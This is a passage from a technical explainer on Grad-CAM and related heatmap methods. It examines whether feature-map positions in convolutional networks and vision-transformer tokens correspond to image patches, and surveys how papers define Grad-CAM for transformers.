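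The perfect score is less surprising than it looks, since the researchers trained the network for this task and gave it one channel per cell. Two further experiments matter more because they used networks trained for other tasks. In the first, the researchers froze a ResNet-18 that had learned only to classify ImageNet pictures and trained one small layer on top of it. They could still decode the location, though not after shuffling. In the second, they took a network that labels street scenes and found the feature channels whose averages changed most between a scene and its mirror image. Switching off the top 500 of its 2,048 channels lowered the network's score from 74.0% to 64.7%, while switching off 500 random channels lowered it to 70.5%. So at least this network relies on such channels.

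In earlier work, members of the same group attributed much of this information about absolute position to the zero padding. That fits the receptive-field calculation, in which nearly every unit's receptive field includes part of the border.

This evidence undermines one argument for choosing the last convolutional layer, though it doesn't show that a network stores the content of one place at the feature-map position of another. Selvaraju and colleagues chose that layer, arguing that fully connected layers lose spatial information, but Islam and colleagues' networks kept the information in a layer with no grid. Such a layer lacks spatial correspondence, so a network can encode where a dog is without having any unit that we could draw at the dog's position.

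### What training leaves open

Zhou and colleagues projected CAM's map onto the image by "simply upsampling" it. Mucsányi and colleagues treat this step as an assumption that is not strictly guaranteed to hold, even for ResNets, because a unit's receptive field does not coincide with the square it covers in the enlarged map. CALM, a later method that treats the location of the decisive cue as a hidden variable, fixes several of CAM's other faults, but they criticize it too for enlarging its map without accounting for receptive fields.

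Training does not guarantee that a position in the feature map stands for the same place in the image. In a network with global average pooling, the score depends only on the average of each feature channel. Shuffling the 196 positions just before the averaging would leave every score unchanged, and so would not change the error that training is meant to reduce. The training signal therefore cannot favour the correct arrangement over any other. The dog's features stay near the dog because each convolution has a small window and randomly initialised kernels have no preferred direction.

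Prototype networks have the same problem. They classify a picture by comparing positions in the hidden grid with stored examples, and the part of the picture that matched, such as a bird's beak, is shown as the reason for the answer. If the position does not stand for the beak, that reason is false. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) calls the assumed link between hidden patches and the input "dubious" and replaces the enlargement with a calculation of each unit's exact receptive field. This is sound, but its usefulness depends on the network. For a central unit in VGG-16, the exact field would be a box covering about three quarters of the photograph.

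The other remedy is to train the network so that positions in its feature map correspond to places in the image. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) describes passing each image through the network twice, once whole and once with everything outside the matched region masked. If the match changes, pixels outside the region must have contributed to it, and an extra term in the training objective penalises the change. Off-the-shelf classifiers are trained without this term, so people who use Grad-CAM on them can't rely on this remedy.

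### The network that cannot use the bottom of the picture

A heatmap's error is hard to measure when nobody knows what the correct heatmap looks like. Taimeskhanov and colleagues avoided this problem with the experiment on a masked classifier described earlier. They also proved a theorem about a much smaller network.

The network in the theorem has one convolutional layer with $V$ kernels, a ReLU, max pooling, and a single linear layer that outputs the score. The researchers set the linear layer's weights to zero for the lower half of the pooled grid. They draw all the other weights at random, as at the start of training, from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. With more than 20 kernels, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position $p$ satisfies

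$$\mathbb{E}[L_p]\;\ge\;\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m_p\rVert$$

where $m_p$ is the patch of pixels that the kernels cover at $p$, and the grid measures $h\times w$ before pooling and $h'\times w'$ after it. The right-hand side is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, and it is the same for the half that the network uses and the half that it cannot use.

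The proof takes three steps. Grad-CAM's weight for a feature channel is an average over the linear layer's weights, half of which are zero, so it is a random number centred on zero. The weighted sum of the channels at $p$ is then also centred on zero, with a spread that depends on how active the channels are there. Finally, the ReLU removes the negative outcomes and keeps the positive ones, which makes the expected value positive. (The 20 comes from a standard inequality that stops the activity at $p$ from being unusually low.)

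Before the ReLU, the expected score is zero everywhere, so the theorem does not describe a tendency to favour the unused half. In this random network, Grad-CAM responds to activity whether or not anything downstream uses it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the main limitation is that their analysis covers only untrained networks. They defend it by citing work in which certain networks stay close to their starting weights throughout training, and they ran the experiment to find out whether the problem persists in a realistic case.

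Besides masking the VGG-16, they removed its last pooling layer, so the full 14 × 14 grid reaches the first fully connected layer. They say accuracy fell only slightly because the subjects of ImageNet pictures are usually centred, which leaves enough information in the upper part of the picture.

Each of the two test sets has 100 pictures, one for each of 100 animal classes. The pasted pictures have an obvious seam below row 170, where one photograph gives way to another, so the researchers added the generated set for realism. The table gives the norm of each map within the unusable strip as a percentage of the norm of the whole map, on average:

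| Method | Pasted pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

A uniform map would score 49% on this measure, because its norm is proportional to the square root of the area. Grad-CAM scores 22.7%, which is well below that but still far from the correct score of zero. EigenCAM, which extracts the dominant pattern in the activations and does not use the class score, does no better than a uniform map. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passes the usual randomisation tests for saliency maps, so those tests would not have detected this fault.

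Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM also mark the strip, even though they use no gradients, because they too give each channel a single weight. Score-CAM weights a channel by the score the network gives when the channel's map masks the photograph, and Ablation-CAM weights it by how much the score falls when the channel is removed. HiResCAM is the only method in the table that does not mark the strip. It keeps a separate gradient for each position, and that gradient is zero in all nine disconnected rows.

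### Two errors in opposite directions

HiResCAM's perfect score hides a different mistake, which the receptive-field calculation exposes. We number the rows of pixels from 1. VGG's four pooling layers put the centre of the first grid row at pixel row 8.5, and each further grid row lies 16 pixels lower, so the fifth, the last one still connected, has its centre at 72.5. Its field is 196 pixels high. The outermost rows of the field therefore lie 97.5 pixels from the centre, and the lowest of them is

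$$72.5+97.5=170$$

Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced the zeros back through the layers and found that 54 rows (171 to 224), or 24% of the picture, cannot affect the output.

The enlarged HiResCAM map is blank from row 89 down, which is 61% of the picture. Interpolation blends the fifth grid row, centred at 72.5, into the sixth, which is centred at 88.5 and contains only zeros, so the heat fades out between them. The network can use rows 89 to 170, which cover 37% of the picture, but HiResCAM will leave them blank whatever they contain.

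The study thus separates two errors that are combined in an ordinary heatmap. The first is giving a whole feature channel one weight, which puts heat on places that have no influence. The second is enlarging the grid as if each position responded only to its own square, which takes heat away from influential places. HiResCAM corrects only the first. In other networks, enlargement can also put heat in the wrong place, as it would in Zhang and Günther's deeper face-recognition networks, where the top row of the grid depends on the middle of the face.

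The blank band is large, but its influence is probably modest. In the idealised VGG with equal weights, it supplies about a tenth of the total influence on the five connected rows, mostly from near its upper edge. A user who took the blank area to be unimportant would usually be only slightly wrong. But if the decisive detail in a picture lay in the band, the user would be misled and could not tell this from the map.

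Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau's 2025 short version of the study, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, reprints the table with HiResCAM's zeros but omits the 61%.

How far the findings apply to other networks depends on those networks' final layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave extending the theory to ResNet-like networks for future work. In a ResNet with global average pooling, the weighting error disappears at the last convolutional layer, because Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map there. The enlargement error remains and may well be worse, since a deep ResNet has wider receptive fields than VGG.

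## How is Grad-CAM defined for a vision transformer?

Grad-CAM has no single definition for a vision transformer, which has no convolutional feature maps. Anyone who applies it must choose a hidden array to treat as the feature map. A common choice is the set of patch tokens that enter the network's last block. In the standard design, the tokens that leave the last block give a blank map, even though they look like the closer match to a last convolutional layer. Wall and colleagues found that most papers don't fully describe the choices made.

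### What a vision transformer computes

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT. We will use ViT-B/16, the smallest of the paper's three model sizes, with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It cuts a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches in a 14 × 14 grid, the same size as the grid in VGG's last convolutional layer. A learned matrix turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called its patch token, and the network adds a learned vector that depends on the patch's place in the list of tokens. The list starts with a class token, which has no corresponding patch.

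The 197 tokens then pass through 12 blocks. Write $z_p$ for token $p$, where $p=0$ is the class token and 1 to 196 are the patches. Each block updates every token twice:

$$z'_p=z_p+\mathrm{Attn}_p\big(\mathrm{LN}(z_0),\dots,\mathrm{LN}(z_{196})\big),\qquad z^{\text{new}}_p=z'_p+\mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(z'_p)\big)$$

LN (layer normalisation) rescales the 768 numbers of one token. The MLP, a small fully connected network, also works on one token at a time. Only the attention step, Attn, moves information between tokens. Attn and the MLP each add their output to a token instead of replacing it, so each slot in the list holds a running sum from the first block to the last. This running sum is called the residual stream.

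The attention step has 12 heads that work in parallel. With $u_p=\mathrm{LN}(z_p)$ and learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, one head computes

$$A_{pj}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q u_p)\cdot(W_K u_j)}{8}\right),\qquad s_p=\sum_j A_{pj}\,W_V u_j$$

The attention weight $A_{pj}$ sets how much token $j$ contributes to $s_p$, a vector of 64 numbers computed for token $p$. The weights for each $p$ add up to 1. Another learned matrix combines the vectors from the 12 heads into the update for token $p$. Even in the first block, a token in the top left corner can receive information from the bottom right corner, whereas a 3 × 3 convolution can only combine neighbouring positions.

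After the last block, a linear classifier computes the dog score from the class token alone:

$$y=w\cdot\mathrm{LN}(z_0)+b$$

### Grad-CAM on patch tokens

One common version of Grad-CAM for a ViT follows the convolutional recipe closely:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record one array of tokens, $h_{k,p}$, where $k$ is now an embedding dimension and $p$ a token.
2. Differentiate the dog score back to that array.
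3. Drop the class token from both the activations and the gradients.
4. Average the gradients of each embedding dimension over the 196 patch tokens: $\alpha_k=\frac{1}{196}\sum_{p\ge 1}\partial y/\partial h_{k,p}$.
5. Compute a score for each patch, $L_p=\max\left(0,\sum_k\alpha_k h_{k,p}\right)$.
6. Arrange the 196 scores in a 14 × 14 grid, row by row, and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph.

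The only new steps are dropping the class token and arranging the scores in a grid. The guide *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* does both in a few lines of code. Its example network has 145 tokens. The code removes the first, arranges the other 144 in a 12 × 12 grid and treats the embedding dimensions as feature channels.

The guide says that these 144 tokens "actually represent a 12x12 2D image". The code only ensures that each token has the same number as a patch, which is spatial correspondence in the index sense. The network may make little use of the grid. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that the position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout when training starts, so the network has to learn it. They also trained a version without position vectors, which receives the patches as an unordered collection. In a test with five labelled pictures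 per class, it reached 61.4% accuracy, against 64.2% for the standard version. One could still arrange this version's tokens in a grid and draw heatmaps, although it has no information about where any patch came from.

Wall and colleagues also object that Grad-CAM assumes each feature channel detects a meaningful visual pattern by itself, which embedding dimensions may not do. The formula doesn't require this. If we mix the 768 dimensions with any invertible matrix and adjust the later weights to compensate, the activations and gradients both change, but their product $\sum_k\alpha_k h_{k,p}$ stays the same, so the heatmap does too. The formula does require a given direction in the embedding space to matter equally to the score at every patch, the same assumption that failed in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' masked network.

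### Why the last block's output gives a blank map

In a convolutional network, Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer. The obvious counterpart in a ViT is the output of block 12, but the classifier's formula contains only $z_0$ from that output. Changing a patch token there cannot change the score, so

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_p}=0\quad\text{for every } p\ge 1$$

Averaging 196 zeros gives $\alpha_k=0$ for every embedding dimension, so the map is zero everywhere. Chefer, Gur and Wolf noticed this when they needed Grad-CAM as a baseline for the method in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020).

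Using activations from slightly earlier in the last block doesn't help. The MLP and the second normalisation handle each token separately, so what they compute for a patch token affects only that token's output, which the classifier ignores. The same is true of each attention head's result $s_p$ at a patch. The gradients for all of these are therefore zero.

The class token still has a gradient, and some adaptations use it to weight the patch tokens:

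$$\hat\alpha_k=\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{k,0}},\qquad L_p=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\hat\alpha_k h_{k,p}\Big)$$

At the output of the last block, this usually produces a heatmap, but the heatmap is not evidence that the dog score depends on the patch tokens there. Replacing all 196 of them with zeros would blank the heatmap and leave the dog score exactly the same. The heatmap shows roughly how a patch token would affect the dog score if the classifier used it in place of the class token. That may reveal something about the token's content, but training gives little reason to trust it. Cheng et al. (2025) describe the other tokens in the last layer as untrained. The last block's MLP learns only from its effect on the class token, so whatever it does to the patch tokens is a by-product.

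The blank map comes from using a class token, which a transformer doesn't need. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used one to stay close to the transformers used for text. They also tried averaging the patch tokens and applying a linear classifier to the average, as a ResNet does. This performed very poorly at first, but worked about as well as the class token once they changed the learning rate. If such a network normalises each token before averaging, the derivative of the score with respect to each normalised patch token is $w_k/196$. Grad-CAM then reduces to CAM, as it does in a ResNet, and the map shows exactly how much each token contributes to the score.

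### What the gradient measures at the last block's input

The input to block 12 avoids the problem because the class token still has one attention step ahead of it, in which it takes information from the patches. Let $g$ be the gradient of the dog score with respect to $s_0$, one head's result for the class token. For a patch $j$, differentiating the attention formula gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial u_j}=A_{0j}\left[W_V^{\top}g+\frac{g\cdot(W_V u_j-s_0)}{8}\,W_K^{\top}W_Q u_0\right]$$

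and the full gradient adds up these terms for the 12 heads. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing what the class token takes from the patch. The second is the effect of changing how much it takes. Both are multiplied by $A_{0j}$, so a patch has a gradient near zero if the class token gives it almost no attention in any head.

Grad-CAM then averages these gradients over the patches, which loses the distinction between patches the class token attends to and patches it ignores. Suppose there are only two patches, one of a dog and one of a cat, and consider a single embedding dimension. The class token gives the dog patch an attention weight of 0.9 and the cat patch 0.1, and their activations are 1 and 3. If we hold the attention weights fixed, the score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, and three quarters of it comes from the dog patch. The gradients are 0.9 and 0.1, which average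 to 0.5, so Grad-CAM's map is 0.5 for the dog patch and 1.5 for the cat patch. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, would give 0.9 and 0.3. In a real network, the attention weights also depend on the activations, so even this product would be an approximation.

### Six places to take features

Wall and colleagues list six arrays in each transformer block that could serve as the feature map. The sizes in the table are for ViT-B/16, and the last column follows from the derivation above.

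| Array | Size | Gradient for the patches in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised tokens before attention | 197 × 768 | Not zero in general |
| Attention weights of one head | 197 × 197 | Zero except in the class token's row |
| Result of one head | 197 × 64 | Zero |
| Normalised tokens before the MLP | 197 × 768 | Zero |
| Output of the MLP | 197 × 768 | Zero |
| Output of the block | 197 × 768 | Zero |

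They leave out $z'_p$, the tokens between the two updates of a block, because they consider these tokens closer to the residual sums inside a deep convolutional network than to an activation map. One could draw a map from these tokens too.

For each array, the weights can come from the average gradient over the patch tokens or from the gradient at the class token. ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, so six arrays per block and two weightings give 144 maps. Wall and colleagues also draw the class token's attention weights in each block, without gradients. This brings the total to 156 maps, some of them blank, which is the "well over 100" mentioned earlier. In their figures, the middle blocks often produce more plausible maps than the last block. They warn that researchers could pick the most convincing map, intentionally or not, and readers would have no way to tell.

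One of the most common choices among the six arrays is the normalised tokens before attention, which the widely used software library pytorch-grad-cam also uses. Wall and colleagues write that these tokens do not take relationships between patches into account because they come before the attention step, but this is true only in the first block. The normalised tokens in block 12 are the rescaled output of block 11, so they have already been through 11 attention steps, and normalising each token separately does not undo the mixing. An array's depth in the network therefore probably matters more to spatial correspondence than its position within a block. The output of block 2 has been through only two attention steps, yet the taxonomy treats block outputs as the less spatial choice.

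For arrays that exist separately for each head, one also has to choose whether to add up the heads before or after setting negative values to zero. The order can change which patch has the highest score. Suppose two heads give the dog patch scores of 3 and −2, and the cat patch 1 and 1. If we add first, the dog patch gets 1 and the cat patch gets 2. If we set negative values to zero first, the dog patch gets 3 and the cat patch still gets 2.

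### Using attention weights as the feature map

The class token's row of attention weights already contains one number per patch, so it may seem a natural basis for a heatmap. An attention-based version of Grad-CAM treats each head as a feature channel. It averages $\partial y/\partial A_{0p}$ over the patches to get a coefficient for each head, then multiplies each head's attention weights by its coefficient and sums the results across heads.

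Many published versions skip the averaging and multiply each attention weight by its own gradient. In the last block, this product has a simple interpretation. The derivative of the score with respect to $A_{0p}$ is $g\cdot W_V u_p$, so the product is

$$A_{0p}\,\big(g\cdot W_V u_p\big)$$

This measures how what the class token receives from patch $p$ through that head affects the score, when we approximate the rest of the network as linear. It has the same advantage over the averaged version that HiResCAM has over Grad-CAM. One weakness is that the attention weights in a row must add up to 1, so they cannot change independently. If the content available to the class token is the same at every token, and that content raises the dog score, the map will highlight the patches with the most attention, even though moving attention from one patch to another would not change the score.

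Chefer and colleagues used an attention-based version of Grad-CAM as their baseline. They say the best method they found was to treat the class token in the last attention layer as the feature map, leaving out its score for itself. Wall and colleagues classify this as the class token's row of attention weights, but note that the description doesn't specify how the heads are combined or exactly which array is meant.

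The Grad-CAM baseline did badly. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, its average overlap with the objects was 40.8%, compared with 46.4% for the last block's attention weights without gradients and 62.0% for Chefer and colleagues' own method, which propagates relevance through all the layers. Chefer and colleagues also removed pixels from ImageNet's validation pictures, starting with those ranked highest in each map, and measured the classifier's average accuracy as they went. Lower accuracy is better here, because it means that the classifier relied on those pixels. Accuracy was 34.1% with Grad-CAM and 24.0% with the raw attention weights. Grad-CAM was the only baseline that gave clearly different maps for two objects in the same picture, although Chefer and colleagues did not find those maps convincing.

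These figures describe one version of Grad-CAM, applied in one block, so they do not show that Grad-CAM in general works poorly on transformers. Wall and colleagues object to using this version as a baseline for the same reason. The choice of block does not explain the poor result, since Chefer and colleagues' method still reached an overlap of 59.9% when they restricted it to the last block.

### Pictures combined with text

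Some networks score how well a picture and a sentence match. In many of them, the text tokens take information from the image tokens through cross-attention, which works like the attention described above except that $p$ is a text token and $j$ is an image token. For the caption "A dog on a white bed", the row of attention weights for "dog" has one weight for each patch, so we can arrange it in a grid.

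Everything the cross-attention block computes after the attention weights has one vector per text token. The vector for "dog" may contain information from all over the picture, but the vectors follow the order of the words, so they can't be arranged in an image grid. Wall and colleagues conclude that only two of the arrays in such a block, the attention weights and the normalised image tokens that enter it, can produce a heatmap. The other four lack even an index that corresponds to positions in the image.

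To draw a map for text token $j$, one can weight each head $h$ by its average gradient in that token's row:

$$\alpha_{h,j}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_p\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{h}_{jp}},\qquad L_{j,p}=\max\Big(0,\sum_h\alpha_{h,j}\,A^{h}_{jp}\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the matching score and $Z$ is the number of patches. Wall and colleagues drew these maps for the caption about the dog with BLIP, a model that combines pictures and text. The maps varied between words and layers. In the later layers, the maps for ordinary words became diffuse or disappeared, because the model computes its score from a class token on the text side and the other text tokens have less and less influence on it. The blank map in a ViT has the same cause. One remedy is to apply the head weights from the class token's row to the row for "dog". This restores the map, but the weights no longer measure how much the attention from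 "dog" matters to the score.

*Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) contains the adaptation of Grad-CAM that later papers in Wall and colleagues' survey use most often. Its model, ALBEF, produces two scores for a picture and a sentence, and Li and colleagues computed a map for each. The first score measures how similar the picture and the sentence are before the model combines them, and its map uses self-attention in the last layer of the image encoder. The second is a matching score from the part of the model that combines them, and its map uses cross-attention in that part's third layer.

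Li and colleagues used both maps to find the object that a phrase describes, by ranking boxes proposed by a separate detector. On the validation set of RefCOCO+, a standard dataset for this task, the cross-attention map found the right object 58.5% of the time and the self-attention map 51.6%. Both maps are called "Grad-CAM" and come from the same model. We can't tell from this comparison which array better explains a given score, because the two maps explain different scores. The comparison also measures localisation, and Li and colleagues describe the third layer as specialising in linking words to places, so we should expect that layer to do well.

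Such a model's map for "dog" also means something different from an image classifier's. It concerns the match between the picture and the whole caption, so changing another word in the caption could change the map.

### What published papers report

To find out how researchers apply Grad-CAM to vision transformers, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar on 17 April 2026 for papers since 2021 that mention both. They kept about 550 papers that were available from the open archive of the main computer vision conferences, the proceedings of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, or the journal *IEEE Access*. They checked these by hand and read all 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a vision transformer or a similar network.

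| Source given for the method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only methods built for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| A justification, or earlier work on ViTs that the paper says it follows | 26 | 15% |
| Earlier work on ViTs, without saying whether the paper follows it | 18 | 10% |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam library | 17 | 10% |
| None | 13 | 7% |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 introduced a distinct adaptation or described one in enough detail to count, and the other 13 followed one of these. Eight of those followed ALBEF's adaptation and three followed Chefer and colleagues'. Nine of the 13 adaptations were not followed by any other paper in the survey.

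Even these better-documented adaptations have gaps. Six use token features and seven use attention weights, but five of the 13 don't specify exactly where in the network the features come from. In one, for a network that classifies lung nodules, each token gets a weight equal to its average gradient over the embedding dimensions. The published formula then adds up the weighted tokens:

$$\text{Map}=\max\Big(0,\sum_p w_p h_p\Big)$$

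Taken literally, this sums over the patches and leaves one number per embedding dimension, so there are no per-patch values to arrange in a grid. The researchers presumably did something else in their code, but readers cannot tell what.

The survey is based on what papers report, and researchers who cite only the original Grad-CAM may still have used well-defined code. The 17 papers that cite the library may have followed its example, in which case a reader could often reproduce their maps. Wall and colleagues acknowledge that some authors may have used a clear procedure without describing it, and that they themselves had to infer many details. They also define Grad-CAM and ViT broadly, and their sources leave out most specialist journals, including medical ones. The percentages therefore describe a large part of the computer vision literature, not every use of the method.

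The survey shows that the name "Grad-CAM" often does not identify a specific method. Wall and colleagues did not test whether the maps were faithful, and they say that a fully specified map can still be a poor explanation. Of the 175 papers, 135 used the maps only as illustrations, 17 used them for quantitative analysis, and 23 built them into a larger method, for example to choose which patches to mask. The ambiguity matters most in the last two groups. In the 23 papers that built the maps into a method, an undocumented choice about how to compute them can change the results as well as the figures.

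### What a paper needs to specify

Wall and colleagues don't recommend one version over the others. They ask researchers to report:

1. the array that serves as the feature map;
2. how its entries map back to the picture, including what happens to the class token and any other token without a patch;
3. the score that the gradients come from, and whether it is taken before or after the softmax;
4. which dimensions the method averages, adds up or discards;
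5. the layer, and how the method combines the attention heads;
6. why the chosen array can support the claim that the paper makes.

The third point can matter as much as the array. CLIP-ES, one of the 13 adaptations, uses the normalised tokens before the last attention step but takes its gradients after the softmax over classes, so competition between classes affects the map. In CLIP-ES, computing the score from the class token gave sharper maps that covered less of the object, while averaging the patch tokens gave more complete maps.

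Most of these details fit in a sentence or two. For our classifier, a researcher could write: "We took the normalised tokens before attention in block 12 of ViT-B/16, dropped the class token, and averaged the gradients of the dog score before the softmax over the 196 patch tokens. We summed over the 768 embedding dimensions, set negative totals to zero, arranged the results row by row in a 14 × 14 grid, and enlarged it by bilinear interpolation." Citing the original Grad-CAM paper doesn't provide this information. Wall and colleagues accept a citation of a software library only if the citing paper also makes the details clear.

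The last item on the list requires more than a description. If a paper claims that a heatmap shows where the evidence is, Wall and colleagues want a defensible relationship between the chosen array and regions of the image. A researcher can report every step correctly without knowing whether token 57 depends mainly on patch 57 after 11 rounds of attention.

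## Do a transformer's tokens still stand for their own image patches?

In many vision transformers, tokens still roughly stand for their own patches. Even late in the network, a patch token usually carries more information from its own patch than from any other. But many networks store information about the whole image in a few patch tokens, and long training can make tokens in general less local. The architecture doesn't determine how local the tokens are, so the answer depends on the network and the layer.

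### Attention mixes tokens and residual connections preserve them

Attention makes tokens correspond less closely to their own patches. From the first block on, every token's receptive field is the whole photograph, whereas each VGG unit's receptive field is limited to a window.

Residual connections help a token keep representing its own patch, because the patch's content stays in the token's running sum unless a later update cancels it. A token stays more local when the updates are smaller and when less of their content comes from other tokens.

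We can't tell from the attention weights how much the tokens have been mixed. The weight between tokens 57 and 80 in block 12 links two tokens that 11 blocks have already mixed, not two patches. Some of the pattern in the weights may also have no effect. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when a layer has more tokens than each head's output has dimensions, infinitely many sets of attention weights give the same output. ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens and 64 dimensions per head, so each row of weights could change in at least 132 independent directions without changing the network's answer. A heatmap of raw attention weights includes any part of the pattern that has no effect.

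### The gradient share

A more direct measure is the share of a token's squared input gradient that falls on its own patch:

$$S_p=\frac{\lVert\partial h_p/\partial x_p\rVert^2}{\sum_q\lVert\partial h_p/\partial x_q\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_p$ is the token and $x_q$ the pixels of patch $q$. The derivative is a table with an entry for each number in the token and each pixel value in the patch, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The share $S_p$ is 1 if the token depends only on its own patch, and 1/196, or 0.5%, if it depends equally on all 196 patches. If we add a little independent random noise to every pixel, $S_p$ is the fraction of the resulting variation in the token that comes from its own patch.

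Suppose that a picture has three patches and each token is a single number. Attention gives all three tokens equal weight, and each block adds their average to every token. After one block, the first token is

$$h_1=x_1+\tfrac{1}{3}(x_1+x_2+x_3)$$

Its derivatives are 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3, with squares of 16/9, 1/9 and 1/9, so its gradient share is 16/18, or 89%. After a second block of the same kind, the derivatives are 2, 1 and 1, and the share is 4/6, or 67%. The table compares this network with one that has no residual connection and one that adds only a tenth of the average:

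| What each block does | Share after 1 block | After 2 blocks | After 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces each token with the average | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Adds the average to each token | 89% | 67% | 33% |
| Adds a tenth of the average | 99.8% | 99% | 74% |

A residual connection therefore slows the mixing without preventing it. With large updates, 12 blocks are enough to make the three tokens almost interchangeable. With small ones, each token still depends mostly on its own patch at the end. (A real network also normalises its tokens and computes new attention weights for every picture.)

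Squaring the derivatives can hide a token's slight dependence on many patches. If we extend the last row of the table to 196 patches, the token's own patch has 98% of the squared derivatives after 12 blocks, but only 32% of the unsquared ones, because squaring nearly erases the tiny influence of each of the other 195 patches. If the whole photograph became brighter, those influences would add up, and the token's own patch would account for only 32% of the token's change. A high squared share therefore rules out strong dependence on a few distant patches, but not dependence spread across the whole picture.

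Brunner and colleagues applied the unsquared version to BERT, a 12-layer language model whose inputs are words or pieces of words. Over 408 examples with an average of 58 tokens, a token's own input contributed a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. An equal split among 58 inputs would give about 1.7%. In the last two layers, another input contributed more than the token's own for 30% of tokens, so those tokens did not correspond to their own inputs in the influence sense.

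Brunner and colleagues could still match 93% of last-layer tokens to their own inputs by training a linear map to reconstruct each token's input and picking the closest input in the same text. A token can hold enough information to identify its own input while being mostly sensitive to other inputs. An activation-map method needs each token to be sensitive mainly to its own patch, so a test that only recovers a token's identity would make the heatmap look better justified than it is.

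### The first studies of images

The early work on images is now mainly of historical interest because it studied networks from before 2023, but it set out the disagreement that continued in later work. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared each token in a network's final block with every patch of the input. They used centred kernel alignment, a score that is high when pictures that are similar in a given patch also have similar vectors in a given token. They averaged the score over 20 runs of 10,240 pictures each.

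In vision transformers trained with a class token, tokens from the interior of the picture were most similar to their own patches. Tokens at the edge also resembled patches elsewhere along the edge. Positions in the last layer of a ResNet were much less specific, each about equally similar to a broad set of patches. Tokens were also less local in a transformer that Raghu and colleagues trained with average pooling instead of a class token.

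Another test measured how well a simple linear classifier could name the picture's class from one token. In the network with a class token, the classifier did poorly on individual patch tokens. In the network with average pooling, it did about as well with one last-layer token as with all of them together. This fits how the networks were trained. Average pooling makes every token contribute to the answer, so training favors tokens that hold information about the whole picture, whereas the network with a class token needs only that token to produce the answer.

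Grad-CAM can give exact contributions for the last tokens of an average-pooled transformer, but those tokens are less local than the last patch tokens of a network with a class token. The more local tokens have no effect on the score.

Raghu and colleagues also measured gradients from the central token back to the pixels, averaged over 32 pictures. Midway through the network, the token depended on the whole picture, with a strong peak at its own patch. They traced the peak to the residual connections. In the later blocks, the central patch no longer dominated the attention step's output before the network added it to the token, but it still dominated the MLP's output. Of the arrays people use for Grad-CAM, a single head's output is therefore riskier than the tokens themselves, even within the same block.

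Attention also depended on the training data. In the lowest blocks of networks trained on 300 million pictures, some heads attended mostly to nearby patches and others to the whole picture. Large networks trained only on ImageNet did not learn heads that attended mostly to nearby patches.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, agreed with Raghu and colleagues about every layer except the last. They mapped how strongly individual units in the MLPs of ViT-B/16 responded at each patch. A unit in layer 5 responded to nearly all the gravel in one picture but not to the lizard standing on it. In the last layer, a unit that detected shopping carts responded almost evenly across the picture.

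Two experiments supported their view that the last layer spreads information to all tokens. In the first, they kept the class token apart from the patches until the twelfth layer, where it started with the same value for every picture. The network still classified 78.61% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly, compared with 84.20% normally. In the second, they applied the classifier, which had been trained on the class token, to a single patch token from the last layer. Accuracy averaged 75.75% over the patch positions and reached 80.16% at the best one.

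Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that after the last layer every token contains roughly the same information, but their second experiment supports only the weaker claim that every token contains enough information to identify the class. A token of 768 numbers can hold both that information and a description of its own patch. The result is still hard to reconcile with Raghu and colleagues' finding that single patch tokens classify poorly, though the two groups used different networks and classifiers. The disagreement matters less for Grad-CAM, because the common version uses the tokens that enter the last block, which both groups found to be local.

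### Rebuilding the picture from its tokens

As another test, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, trained networks to rebuild a picture from a vision model's hidden layers. Pictures rebuilt from the final tokens of ViT-B/16 kept their layout, their colours and much of their detail. Classification accuracy on these pictures was 60%, compared with 84% on pictures rebuilt from the initial patch embeddings. The final tokens therefore still hold much local information, contrary to what Ghiasi and colleagues proposed.

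To find out where that information sits, Rathjens and colleagues replaced a random 20% of the tokens with identical noise and rebuilt the picture. In ViT, the noise appeared in the replaced tokens' patches and left the rest of the picture unaffected, even when they inserted it before the first block and let it pass through all 12.

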